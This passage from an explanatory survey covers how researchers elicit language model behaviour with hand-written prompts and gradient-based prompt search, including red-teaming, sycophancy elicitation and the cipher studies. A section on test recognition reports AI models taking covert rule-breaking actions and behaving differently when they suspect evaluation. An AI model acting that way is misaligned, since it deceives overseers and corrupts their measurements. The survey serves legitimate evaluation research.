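# Prompt-based and optimisation-based methods for studying language model behaviour

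## The two approaches and the questions they answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and produces another (the response). Developers train it on a very large body of text instead of programming its behaviour line by line. They, like everyone else, then have to find out by experiment what it does, such as whether it recalls a given fact, invents sources, or gives up a correct answer when a user objects.

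In a prompt-based method, researchers write the inputs themselves, or vary them by a stated rule, and record the model's responses. In an optimisation-based method, an algorithm repeatedly changes the inputs to raise a score that stands for the behaviour of interest. In both, the model under study is called the target model, and getting it to show a behaviour or capability it may have is called elicitation.

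Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, credit prompting with nearly every major discovery about what language models can do, such as the finding that models do better at mathematics when the prompt ends with a short request to think step by step. They complain that machine learning as a field prefers optimisation to exploration. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, argue instead that fixed tests become outdated because newer models pass nearly all of them, while an algorithm that adapts to the model still finds failures. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a prompt-based study usually measures what a model does on average over some set of prompts, while an optimisation-based study looks for a prompt that makes the model do a particular thing.

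### Tokens, embeddings and p(y|x)

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are short groups of adjacent letters from a fixed vocabulary. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of "encoded", which might become "en", "code" and "d". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and does all its further computation on those numbers. Embeddings are continuous, so an algorithm can change one by a thousandth. Tokens are discrete, and no word lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", which makes it hard to search for prompts using calculus.

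Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response y:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For experimental purposes, a language model is a conditional distribution p(y|x), which assigns a probability to each possible response y given a prompt x. The same prompt can produce different responses. Users can suppress most of this variation by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Dobriban notes that this makes the output repeatable but does not make it more correct.

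### The scorer

The scorer, s(x,y), is a rule, program or judging model that takes the prompt and the response and returns a number for whether the response shows the behaviour, often just 1 for yes and 0 for no. Huang and colleagues study a form of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) in which the target model drops a correct answer after a false correction. For this behaviour, their scorer can be as crude as a check for the string "I made a mistake". Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use the logarithm of p(y|x) as the score when they want one exact response. When they want any response that meets a description, a second language model judges how well the response fits.

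Scorers make mistakes, and the mistakes do not wash out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the relation down. If the true rate of the behaviour is α, and the scorer flags a fraction t of the real cases and a fraction f of everything else, the expected measured rate is

t·α + f·(1 − α)

In their illustration, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the scorer overcounts on one and undercounts on the other. The error is proportionally larger for rare behaviours. With α at 1%, t at 90% and f at 5%, the formula gives 5.9%, most of which is false positives. Optimisation-based methods add another risk, because the algorithm can raise the score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense strings in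 a prompt can provoke rambling responses that judging models wrongly count as successes.

### Average against maximum

With these pieces the two approaches come down to two formulas. Let D be a distribution of prompts, say the questions that customers send to a support service. A prompt-based study usually estimates

A = average of s(x,y), with x drawn from D and y drawn from p(y|x)

by taking n prompts, collecting responses and averaging the scores. Now let X be a set of permitted prompts, say all English messages under 50 words. An optimisation-based study looks for

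x* = the prompt in X with the highest average of s(x,y) over responses y

Li and colleagues state their exact-response task in this form, as finding the prompt x that maximises p(y|x) for a given response y. Trying every prompt is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. A search therefore returns the best prompt it finds. The maximum is at least as high as that prompt's true average score, but how much higher is unknown.

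An invented example shows how both results can hold for one model. Researchers collect 100 ordinary messages in which a user asserts something false, and the model agrees with 2 of them. A second team runs a search and finds that the model agrees 97 times in 100 when the message cites a made-up encyclopaedia entry by volume and page number. If one message in 10,000 has that form, such messages add about a hundredth of a percentage point to the overall rate of agreement, and a random sample of 100 messages has roughly a 1% chance of containing any.

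In a real example, Huang and colleagues took 73 questions with correct answers from an existing benchmark and tested whether a false correction from the user would make the target model back down. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, the benchmark's own pre-written objections worked 0% of the time. A second language model, trained by rewarding it whenever its objection succeeded, reached 46% with one message and 52% with two. Without that training, the second model reached only 1.4%, which shows that the improvement came from the feedback. Because it was trained on the same 73 questions used in the test, the 52% figure doesn't predict its success on new ones. But on another target model, training on a single question still gave about 30% on average, so the second model had learned something more general than memorised tricks.

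Hand-made tests sometimes produce failures more often than a search does. On a different task, keeping to a preference the user had stated earlier in the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B failed 40% of the benchmark's hand-made tests but only 19 to 22% of those from the trained generator.

### Existence claims and frequency claims

An existence claim is a claim that at least one input of a stated kind produces the behaviour. A frequency claim gives the rate at which the behaviour occurs over a stated distribution of inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues make much the same distinction in red teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. They distinguish work that supplies an "existence proof" from work intended to measure a rate.

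One verified case settles the claim that a model can show a behaviour, while a clean test, which finds no cases, is only weak evidence against it. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a procedure reports a case by mistake with probability ε, a reproduced case multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 100 if the procedure errs once in a hundred times. A clean test barely changes those odds, because a model that shows the behaviour only rarely would usually pass too.

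Clean results are evidence about how often a behaviour occurs. If the true rate is q, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. Setting this to 5% for n = 520 gives q = 0.57%, so zero failures in 520 prompts rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about one in 174. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, a rate at that limit would mean more than 5,000 failures daily. The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the test prompts. Kaur points out that a behaviour could occur only on inputs that the test almost never draws but users send all the time, so applying the bound to real use requires a further assumption about how the two distributions relate.

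The rate also depends on the procedure that produced the prompts, the scorer and how many responses the researchers sampled, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. If a prompt has probability p of producing the behaviour in one response, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1% and K = 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 392 tries succeeded. It measures how often an existence claim holds, so it can't be compared directly with a one-try rate.

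### What access permits

The methods a researcher can use depend on how much access they have to the target model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. The grey-box level includes output probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, but only the output probabilities matter for finding prompts.

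| Access | What the researcher sees | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Responses | Hand-written prompts and templates; investigator models; any search that needs only a score per response |
| Output probabilities (part of grey-box) | Responses and the probability of each token | All of the above, plus direct scoring of a chosen response by p(y\|x) |
| Weights (white-box) | The whole computation, including derivatives | All of the above, plus gradient search and continuous prompts |

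An investigator model is a language model trained or instructed to write prompts that elicit a given behaviour. Gradient search uses the derivative of the score with respect to the input to guide changes to the input. A continuous prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that replaces word embeddings and need not match any words.

A researcher who sees only a model's text needs about a million samples, on average, to see a response with probability one in a million, whereas a researcher with access to probabilities can read that figure off in a single pass. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities because outsiders can use them to infer details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Researchers therefore use gradient methods mostly on models with published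 weights. How far the results apply to a closed commercial model depends on transfer, the degree to which a prompt found on one model has the same effect on another.

### Cost, rigour and reproducibility

Studying a model's behaviour takes researchers' time, computing power and queries to the target model. The query budget is the number of inputs that a method may send, and Huang and colleagues judge methods by their success rate relative to the number of queries used. Holtzman and Tan argue that exploring by prompting often takes fewer resources, but they concede that this is hard to prove directly and point instead to the discoveries prompting has produced. Those discoveries are good evidence that prompting is fruitful, but they don't directly show that it uses fewer resources.

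Rigour requires a stated hypothesis, controls, and a test that the hypothesis could fail. Holtzman and Tan use a similar criterion to separate prompt science, which makes falsifiable claims about a model, from prompt engineering, which looks for wording that works and makes no claim about why. They cite experiments with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on. GPT-4 could decode a message but had trouble encoding one with the same cipher, and it performed much worse on shifts that are uncommon on the internet. Each comparison changes one factor and could have shown no difference. A search can meet the same standard if its designers also run it on models where it should fail. If it succeeds equally often on models with and without the supposed flaw, even a high success rate is not evidence of the flaw.

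Reproducibility has two parts. Another researcher who sends the same prompts to the same model under the same settings should get the same result, within sampling error. A researcher who repeats the whole procedure from the start should reach a similar conclusion, even if the prompts differ. The trained generator's 46% success rate, reported above, had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across three training runs, which is a measure of the second part. Both parts require the model to stay available, and Charnock and colleagues list stable access, meaning continued access to the same version after updates have replaced it, among the conditions for independent replication. A result that is reproducible in both ways can still have high prompt sensitivity, which is how much a result changes when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning.

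### A line with a crowded middle

The methods can be ordered by how much the target model's responses influence the choice of the next input. The order starts with a single hand-written prompt, followed by sets of prompts, templates that a program fills in by rule, and prompts from a language model that is given instructions but none of the target's responses. Investigator models trained on a collection of the target's past responses come next. Li and colleagues start with this method, collecting prompts and responses and then training a model to guess the prompt from the response. Other investigator models go further and learn from each new score. Full gradient search is at the far end, and it uses the target's weights to compute how each change to the input would change the score.

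The definitions separate the two approaches by whether they use feedback from a score, but actual studies don't always fit this division. A researcher who rewrites a prompt 30 times until the model complies has searched by hand, and the final wording is evidence about a maximum even though no algorithm was involved. A model trained on the target's old conversations uses the target's responses but no score. Other studies combine the approaches deliberately. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* pairs investigator models with a mathematical lower bound for rare behaviours, then describes preliminary work that varies the features those models found, one controlled sweep at a time, to learn which ones the behaviour depends on.

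## Experiments with hand-written prompts

The simplest controlled experiment on a language model uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose researchers suspect that a model gives up correct answers more readily when the user claims to be an expert. They take 200 questions that the model answers correctly and reply to each answer with the same false objection, once with a sentence saying that the user is a doctor and once without it. If the model backs down more often in the first case, the claim of expertise may be the reason, but so may the extra length. The researchers therefore need a control prompt, in which the user adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as that they are writing from a train. They then measure the effect of expertise as the difference in how often the model backs down between the doctor prompt and the control prompt.

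A sentence in a prompt can improve a model's accuracy even if it adds no information. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Accuracy rose when an opening sentence described the task as a temperature conversion. It also rose, though less, when the opening sentence stated only that the task was to return an answer based on an input, which was already obvious from the rest of the prompt. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the whole improvement to the mention of temperature.

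Because one prompt can produce different responses, researchers either set the temperature to zero or collect several responses per prompt. Extra responses reduce the noise on each question, but ten responses to each of 20 questions are weaker evidence about questions in general than one response to each of 200. The scorer also has to treat both versions of the prompt alike. For example, a check for the string "I made a mistake" would distort the comparison if the model tended to apologise to doctors in other words.

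Every question appears in both conditions, so the analysis can use the difference on each question. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the model backs down for both users on 30, only for the doctor on another 30, and only for the traveller on 10. The rates are then 30% for the doctor and 20% for the traveller, and the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.1 points. With the same rates but a separate set of 200 questions for each user, it would be 4.3 points. Pairing helps because models back down more readily on some questions than on others, and this variation cancels out when the two conditions are compared on the same question.

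Experiments with hand-written prompts support comparisons. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they explicitly avoid claiming that models can't do the hard ones. Almost any style of prompt works for a comparison if both conditions use it. A few hand-written prompts can't establish that a model is unable to do a task, because that would require the model to fail under every way of asking.

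### The shift-cipher study

McCoy and colleagues use shift ciphers as their running example. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift and message, so a person who can decode one message can presumably decode them all. The researchers expected language models to be different, because developers train them mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would be more accurate on ciphers that are common on the internet and on messages that are probable as English text.

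The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded text fits a candidate message, and the second is how probable that message is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second factor would make no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some wrong messages a little weight, and may then choose a common phrase over the right answer. In one of the study's examples, the message ended in "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 produced "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "owl" has a fit of 0.9 and "own" a fit of 0.05. If "own" is 100 times more probable in that position, its relative score is 5, compared with 0.9 for "owl". McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem a model has to solve, and don't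 claim that models carry out this calculation.

To test the first prediction, they counted shift ciphers in C4, a large collection of web text. The three most common shifts were 1 (the textbook example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use to hide spoilers in online forums). They then took 100 sentences from the news site GlobalVoices, encoded them with each of the 25 possible shifts, and asked both models to decode them at temperature zero. Each prompt stated the shift and gave one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and under 3% with any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

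GPT-4's 2% for a shift of 2 is the most telling result, because if difficulty grew with the number of letters to count, a shift of 2 would be easier than a shift of 3 and far easier than 13. Both models also spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly, which counts against the explanation that they process tokens and have no access to single letters. The study does not fully explain why GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real training text has a different mix of documents, which is plausible, but they had no access to that text. They also could not change how often a cipher appeared in it, so this part of the evidence is a correlation across 25 ciphers.

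The researchers could, however, change the messages. They used a smaller language model to replace words in the original sentences with improbable ones of the same length, which produced questions such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words of these sentences gave a third, even less probable set. They checked that the coded inputs were about equally probable in all three sets, so that only the outputs differed in probability. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Each set had 100 sentences, so the standard errors are about 5 and 3 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

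A further test checked a prediction about which mistakes the models would make. One word in each original sentence was changed to a similar but implausible one, as with the owl. Both models produced the plausible wrong sentence more often than the correct one. This is harder to explain away than a drop in accuracy. Improbable sentences might be difficult for many reasons, but few of those would lead the models to the particular wrong word.

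### Reasoning models and newer tests

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Even in the original study, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised decoding accuracy considerably, although accuracy still peaked at the common shifts. In the follow-up *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on an early version of o1, which OpenAI trained to produce a chain of reasoning before it answers. Accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the message, rising from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable.

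The effect of how common a task is had almost disappeared in o1, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. This could be a ceiling effect, since scores near 100% on both versions leave no room for a difference to appear. Harder versions of two tasks did show a difference. When the ciphers were combined with less probable messages, o1 did better on a shift of 13 than on the rare shift of 12, and a harder sorting task also brought the difference back. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens in its hidden reasoning on the second task. Token counts differed for only two of the five tasks, so the evidence here is weaker than for message probability.

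Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning, on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of random letter strings. With a simple open-ended prompt, it got these shares exactly right:

| Task and text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, random strings | 28% | 40% | 32% |
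| Encoding, English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, random strings | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between words and random strings to contamination, meaning that the training data included similar material and the model memorised some of the answers. That could be right, but a random string is also an extremely improbable output, so the results fit McCoy's explanation equally well. The comparison of decoding with encoding is confounded because GPT-4o wrote out the letter-by-letter mapping when it decoded but gave only the answer when it encoded, so the two conditions differ in the amount of reasoning as well as in direction. The amount of reasoning affects accuracy. On English words with a shift of 9, a prompt that asked for the answer alone cut accuracy from 34% to 4%, averaged over decoding and encoding.

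More recently, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 20 model settings on single seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% of them at its highest reasoning setting, so rare shifts alone no longer stop models of this type from decoding words. The test used only highly probable words, from a dataset by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, so it doesn't settle whether improbable messages are still harder.

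In the same study, a prompt that told o3-mini to identify a strategy first and then reason step by step reduced its accuracy at decoding ciphers from 98.4% to 24.6%. At the lowest reasoning setting, accuracy fell less, from 93.6% to 72.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers in the wrong format. If they are right, the scorer rejected hundreds of correctly decoded words, and the 24.6% is not evidence that thinking about strategy makes a model worse at ciphers.

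Random strings can also expose a model's biases. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models have to name the Caesar shift used to encode a string, although the string is random and encodes nothing. All 26 answers (the 25 shifts and no shift) are equally good, so a consistent preference for some of them has to come from the model.

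### Reading the text or the probabilities

All these experiments score the text that the model produced. A researcher with access to token probabilities can also measure differences that don't appear in the text. For example, at temperature zero, a model that gives the right word a probability of 51% and a model that gives it 99% produce the same word.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) examines a related choice, between giving the model some language and asking it a question about language. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method compares the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The other method, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic prompting, quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. To answer correctly, the model must both have the right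 probabilities and be able to report them. Hu and Levy measured the probability of the answer in both cases, so their comparison isolates the effect of phrasing the task as a question.

The experiments covered four tasks and six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose a plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judged whether a single sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as prompting or better, with a few exceptions, such as the strongest GPT-3.5 models on plausible endings. The two methods also agreed less when the prompt's question differed more from next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when they compared two sentences than when they judged each one alone, which is another reason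 to work with pairs.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. They suggest borrowing the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Competence would correspond to the model's probabilities and performance to its answers. They tested models that are small by current standards, gave no worked examples in the prompts, and left out chat models because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for them.

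A small test in *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that GPT-4's reports about itself were unreliable. McCoy and colleagues gave it fifteen problems of kinds it found hard and, after each wrong answer, asked how difficult the problem had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 1 every time. The test was informal, and they regenerated two correct answers to get wrong ones, but it is a reason to study sycophancy by objecting to the model's answers and seeing whether it gives in, instead of asking it whether it would.

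Direct measurement has limits of its own. It works best when the answer is a single word or a fixed sentence. A model can back down in thousands of different wordings, and the probability of any one of them is tiny. With reasoning models there is a further difficulty, because the probability of an answer y is a sum over every chain of reasoning r that could come before it:

p(y|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(y|x, r)

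When a model reasons before answering, the total probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. A single pass through the model can't compute this sum, so researchers have to sample chains of reasoning and average the answer's probability across them. This brings back most of the sampling noise that using probabilities was meant to remove.

### Holtzman and Tan's defence of prompting

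Holtzman and Tan, who cite the cipher study in their case for prompt science, divide the field into exploratory prompting and prompting studies. In exploratory prompting, researchers try new prompts to discover behaviour, while in prompting studies they vary prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. Their example of exploration is a 2023 report in which researchers claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. The "embers" experiments then showed that some of the impressive abilities did not generalise.

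Critics complain that prompting lacks mathematics. Holtzman and Tan reply that existing notation fails to capture much of what is interesting about these models, and point to plant breeders, who developed systematic methods long before anyone understood genes. This is a good defence of exploration, but it is less convincing for prompting studies, since the cipher study is persuasive in large part because of a prediction derived from Bayes' rule.

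Another complaint is that prompts are brittle, because a trivial change of wording can transform the response. Holtzman and Tan argue that this sensitivity is useful, because if moving a comma changes a model's accuracy, a researcher has learned that commas affect the model. They are right when the researcher wants to study the wording itself. But someone who wants to know whether claims of expertise increase sycophancy, and who has tried only one way of claiming expertise, may have measured the effect of that particular phrasing. The remedy is to write several versions of each message and treat them as a sample, as one does with the questions. A related worry is that prompts don't carry over between models. Holtzman and Tan answer that the main prompting methods have carried over, and that checking this helps separate general facts from quirks.

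The rival method they discuss most is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. They argue that prompting works better for large models and complex behaviour, that interpretability explains particular computations more precisely, and that the field needs both. This comparison does little to help a researcher choose between writing prompts and searching for them, because both methods change the model's input. They mostly describe optimisation as something prompt engineers do without trying to understand the result. That is true of many prompt engineers, but a researcher can also run a search and then test a hypothesis about the prompts it finds.

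Critics compare rewording a prompt until the score looks good to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one statistical analysis after another until something is significant. Holtzman and Tan respond that a model has no performance apart from some prompt, and that "the real issue is insufficient prompt optimization." If a better prompt gives a better result, then the model with that prompt has that capability. This seems correct for claims about the best a model can do. It also brings Holtzman and Tan close to supporters of optimisation-based methods, because algorithms can try far more wordings than a person can.

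Reporting only the best of several prompt wordings can overstate a model's typical performance, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 wordings each have a true accuracy of 50%. If each is tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the best score will average about 59% purely by chance. On new questions, the winning wording would fall back to about 50%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting the result on another. They also have to put equal effort into both sides of a comparison, because giving one model a carefully tuned prompt and the other a first draft can produce a difference even when the models are equally good.

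### Models that recognise a test

Holtzman and Tan also claim that language models are easier to study than people because they "do not suffer from observer effects". This is true in the sense that a model normally starts each conversation with no fatigue or memory of the previous trial, and researchers can repeat the trial with a single word changed. But a prompt can contain signs that it is part of a test, and these can affect the response.

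In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result shows that models can make the distinction when asked, but not that they make it unprompted or that it affects their behaviour.

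*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in OpenAI reasoning models. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. A rate measured in an obviously artificial scenario can therefore underestimate the rate in real use, and sending more prompts does not correct this.

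Paired prompts only partly protect against this. If both messages in the sycophancy experiment look equally artificial, and this lowers both rates by the same amount, the difference between the doctor and the traveller stays the same even though both rates are wrong. If the model never backs down once it has identified a test, the difference disappears. The risk is greatest for behaviours that developers train models to avoid, and probably small for decoding ciphers. Researchers who write their own prompts can borrow wording from real conversations, or write a more realistic and a less realistic version of each scenario and treat realism as another factor in the experiment.

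When an algorithm searches for prompts, the model's recognition of a test affects which prompts it finds. If recognising a test suppresses the behaviour, prompts that look like tests get low scores and the algorithm moves away from them. If recognition encourages the behaviour, for instance because the model treats a strange scenario as fiction and plays along, the algorithm moves towards strange scenarios. In either case, a verified success proves that the model can produce the behaviour, but in the second case it is poor evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users. A human reader can often notice that a scenario written by an investigator model is contrived, but it is much harder to say whether the model has treated a string of unrelated tokens from a gradient search as a test, a story or noise.

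## Searching for prompts with gradients

Gradient search produces strings of unrelated tokens because it chooses tokens for their effect on a score, and the basic score doesn't reward grammar. The technique is adapted from model training. A training program computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the score would change if each of the model's internal numbers increased slightly. It then adjusts all those numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gradient search leaves the model unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings instead.

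Suppose a researcher wants to find the wording that best elicits people's birthplaces, and starts with the prompt "Marie Curie was seen in". The prompt's score is the log-probability of "Warsaw" as the next word. The gradient may show that the score would rise if the embedding of "seen" moved slightly in some direction. But the prompt must be made of actual words, and the word nearest to the new embedding is almost certainly still "seen", so rounding to it undoes the step. The researcher could try every word instead, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and five positions to fill, finding the best single change would take 500,000 runs of the model.

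### Estimating the effect of a swap

Using the gradient to guess which words are worth trying takes less computation. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this with a program that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them by topic. They looked for the one-letter change that would do most to make the program misclassify a story. They estimated the effect of every possible change at once, using one forward pass through the program and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. To make several changes, they computed a new gradient after each one, because the estimate is only reliable close to the current text.

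For a language model, let e_w be the embedding of a candidate word, e_current the embedding of the word now at position i, and g the gradient of log p(y|x) at that position. Then

estimated change in log p(y|x) = (e_w − e_current) · g

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The formula treats the score as a straight slope between the old word and the new one.

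Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this estimate to study factual recall in BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in a blank in a sentence. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, they searched for five or seven tokens to put between the subject and the blank. The same tokens had to work for every subject, so the score was the probability of the right answers over a batch of facts. Each step of the search works as follows:

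1. Choose a position and compute the gradient there.
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its estimated change.
3. Put each of the top k words into the prompt in turn, run the model, and compute the true score.
4. Keep the best word and move to another position.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 and k = 100, a step takes about 100 runs instead of 30,000. Details vary by implementation. In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2021 study that reused AutoPrompt, the program picks the position at random and ignores any word that doesn't improve the score.

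To avoid misleading results, Shin and colleagues ranked words on one batch of facts, checked them on another, and tested the finished prompt on facts the search had never used. They also banned proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data, because the search could otherwise have raised the score by writing a common answer into the prompt. BERT got 43% of the facts right with the resulting prompts, compared with 31% with hand-written ones.

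### A step with three candidates

The estimate can rank the wrong word first, which is why the true scores matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each embedding has only two entries, a and b, and that the log-probability of "Warsaw" depends on the word after "Marie Curie was" in this way:

log p = −2 − (a − 2)² − (b − 2)²

The current word, "seen", has the embedding (1, 1), so log p is −4 and the probability of "Warsaw" is 1.8%. The gradient at that point is (2, 2), meaning that a small rise in either entry raises log p by twice as much. For the candidate "buried", with the embedding (3, 0.8), the estimated change is (3 − 1) · 2 + (0.8 − 1) · 2 = 3.6. The same calculation for the other words gives:

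| Word | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated log p | True log p | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buried | (3, 0.8) | +3.6 | −0.4 | −4.44 | 1.2% |
| born | (2, 1.5) | +3.0 | −1.0 | −2.25 | 10.5% |
| hired | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | 1.1% |

"Buried" has the highest estimated score but would make the prompt worse. The true score peaks at (2, 2) and drops beyond it, where "buried" lies, while the estimate keeps rising. With k = 2, the program runs the model on both "buried" and "born", finds that "born" scores higher and keeps it. With k = 1, it would test only "buried" and miss the improvement.

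Shin and colleagues leave e_current out of their formula. This doesn't change the ranking, because including it would subtract the same amount (here, 4) from every candidate's score.

### Training the vectors themselves

Another option is to optimise a continuous prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not match the embeddings of real words. Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021, adds these vectors to the model's input and adjusts them by gradient descent while the model stays fixed. OptiPrompt, introduced by Zhong, Friedman and Chen the same year, applies this idea to factual recall and trains separate vectors for each relation.

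Continuous prompts usually score higher than prompts made of words because they can be adjusted in small steps. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, at deciding whether film reviews were positive. A continuous prompt reached 93% accuracy and the best searches over words reached about 88%, while the model got 81% with no added prompt. However, a continuous prompt works only on the model it was trained for, since other models have different embeddings, and nobody can read it or type it into a chat window.

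Wen and colleagues note that replacing each vector with the nearest word, an obvious way to read a continuous prompt, badly damages a well-trained one. This rounding moves all the vectors at once, sometimes a long way, and the model's response to the resulting words was never tested during training.

The words nearest to a continuous prompt can also be misleading. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks, with an added penalty that pulled the vectors towards a chosen text. They used 62 texts, all irrelevant to the task, and the penalty hardly reduced accuracy. On film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, but its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two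 facts.

This is possible because a region of vectors shares the same nearest word. Two vectors in that region round to the same word, but the model's many layers can turn the small difference between them into a large difference in behaviour. Khashabi and colleagues also tried pulling the vectors towards correct descriptions of the task, which worked no better than pulling them towards irrelevant text. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy, so scale did not make the words more trustworthy, although the largest version had only 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shows that the nearest words are not reliable evidence of what a continuous prompt does, but it doesn't measure how often these mismatches arise in ordinary training, because the researchers created them on purpose.

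Wen and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches by rounding during the search instead of after it. Their program keeps a set of continuous vectors, rounds a copy to the nearest words, computes the gradient for those words, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. Keeping the unrounded vectors lets small steps add up. If two words lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each step moves a vector up by 0.2 from 0, a program that keeps only the rounded result returns to 0 every time. Without that loss, the vector reaches 0.6 after three steps and the nearest word changes. On GPT-2 Large, the method did about as well as earlier searches over words, so it still did worse than continuous prompts.

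### Searching over the prompt and the response

All of these methods need the right response in advance. That suits factual recall, but an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour may know only what kind of response would be a problem. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore let the search change the response as well as the prompt. Their algorithm, ARCA, looks for a prompt x and an output o that maximise

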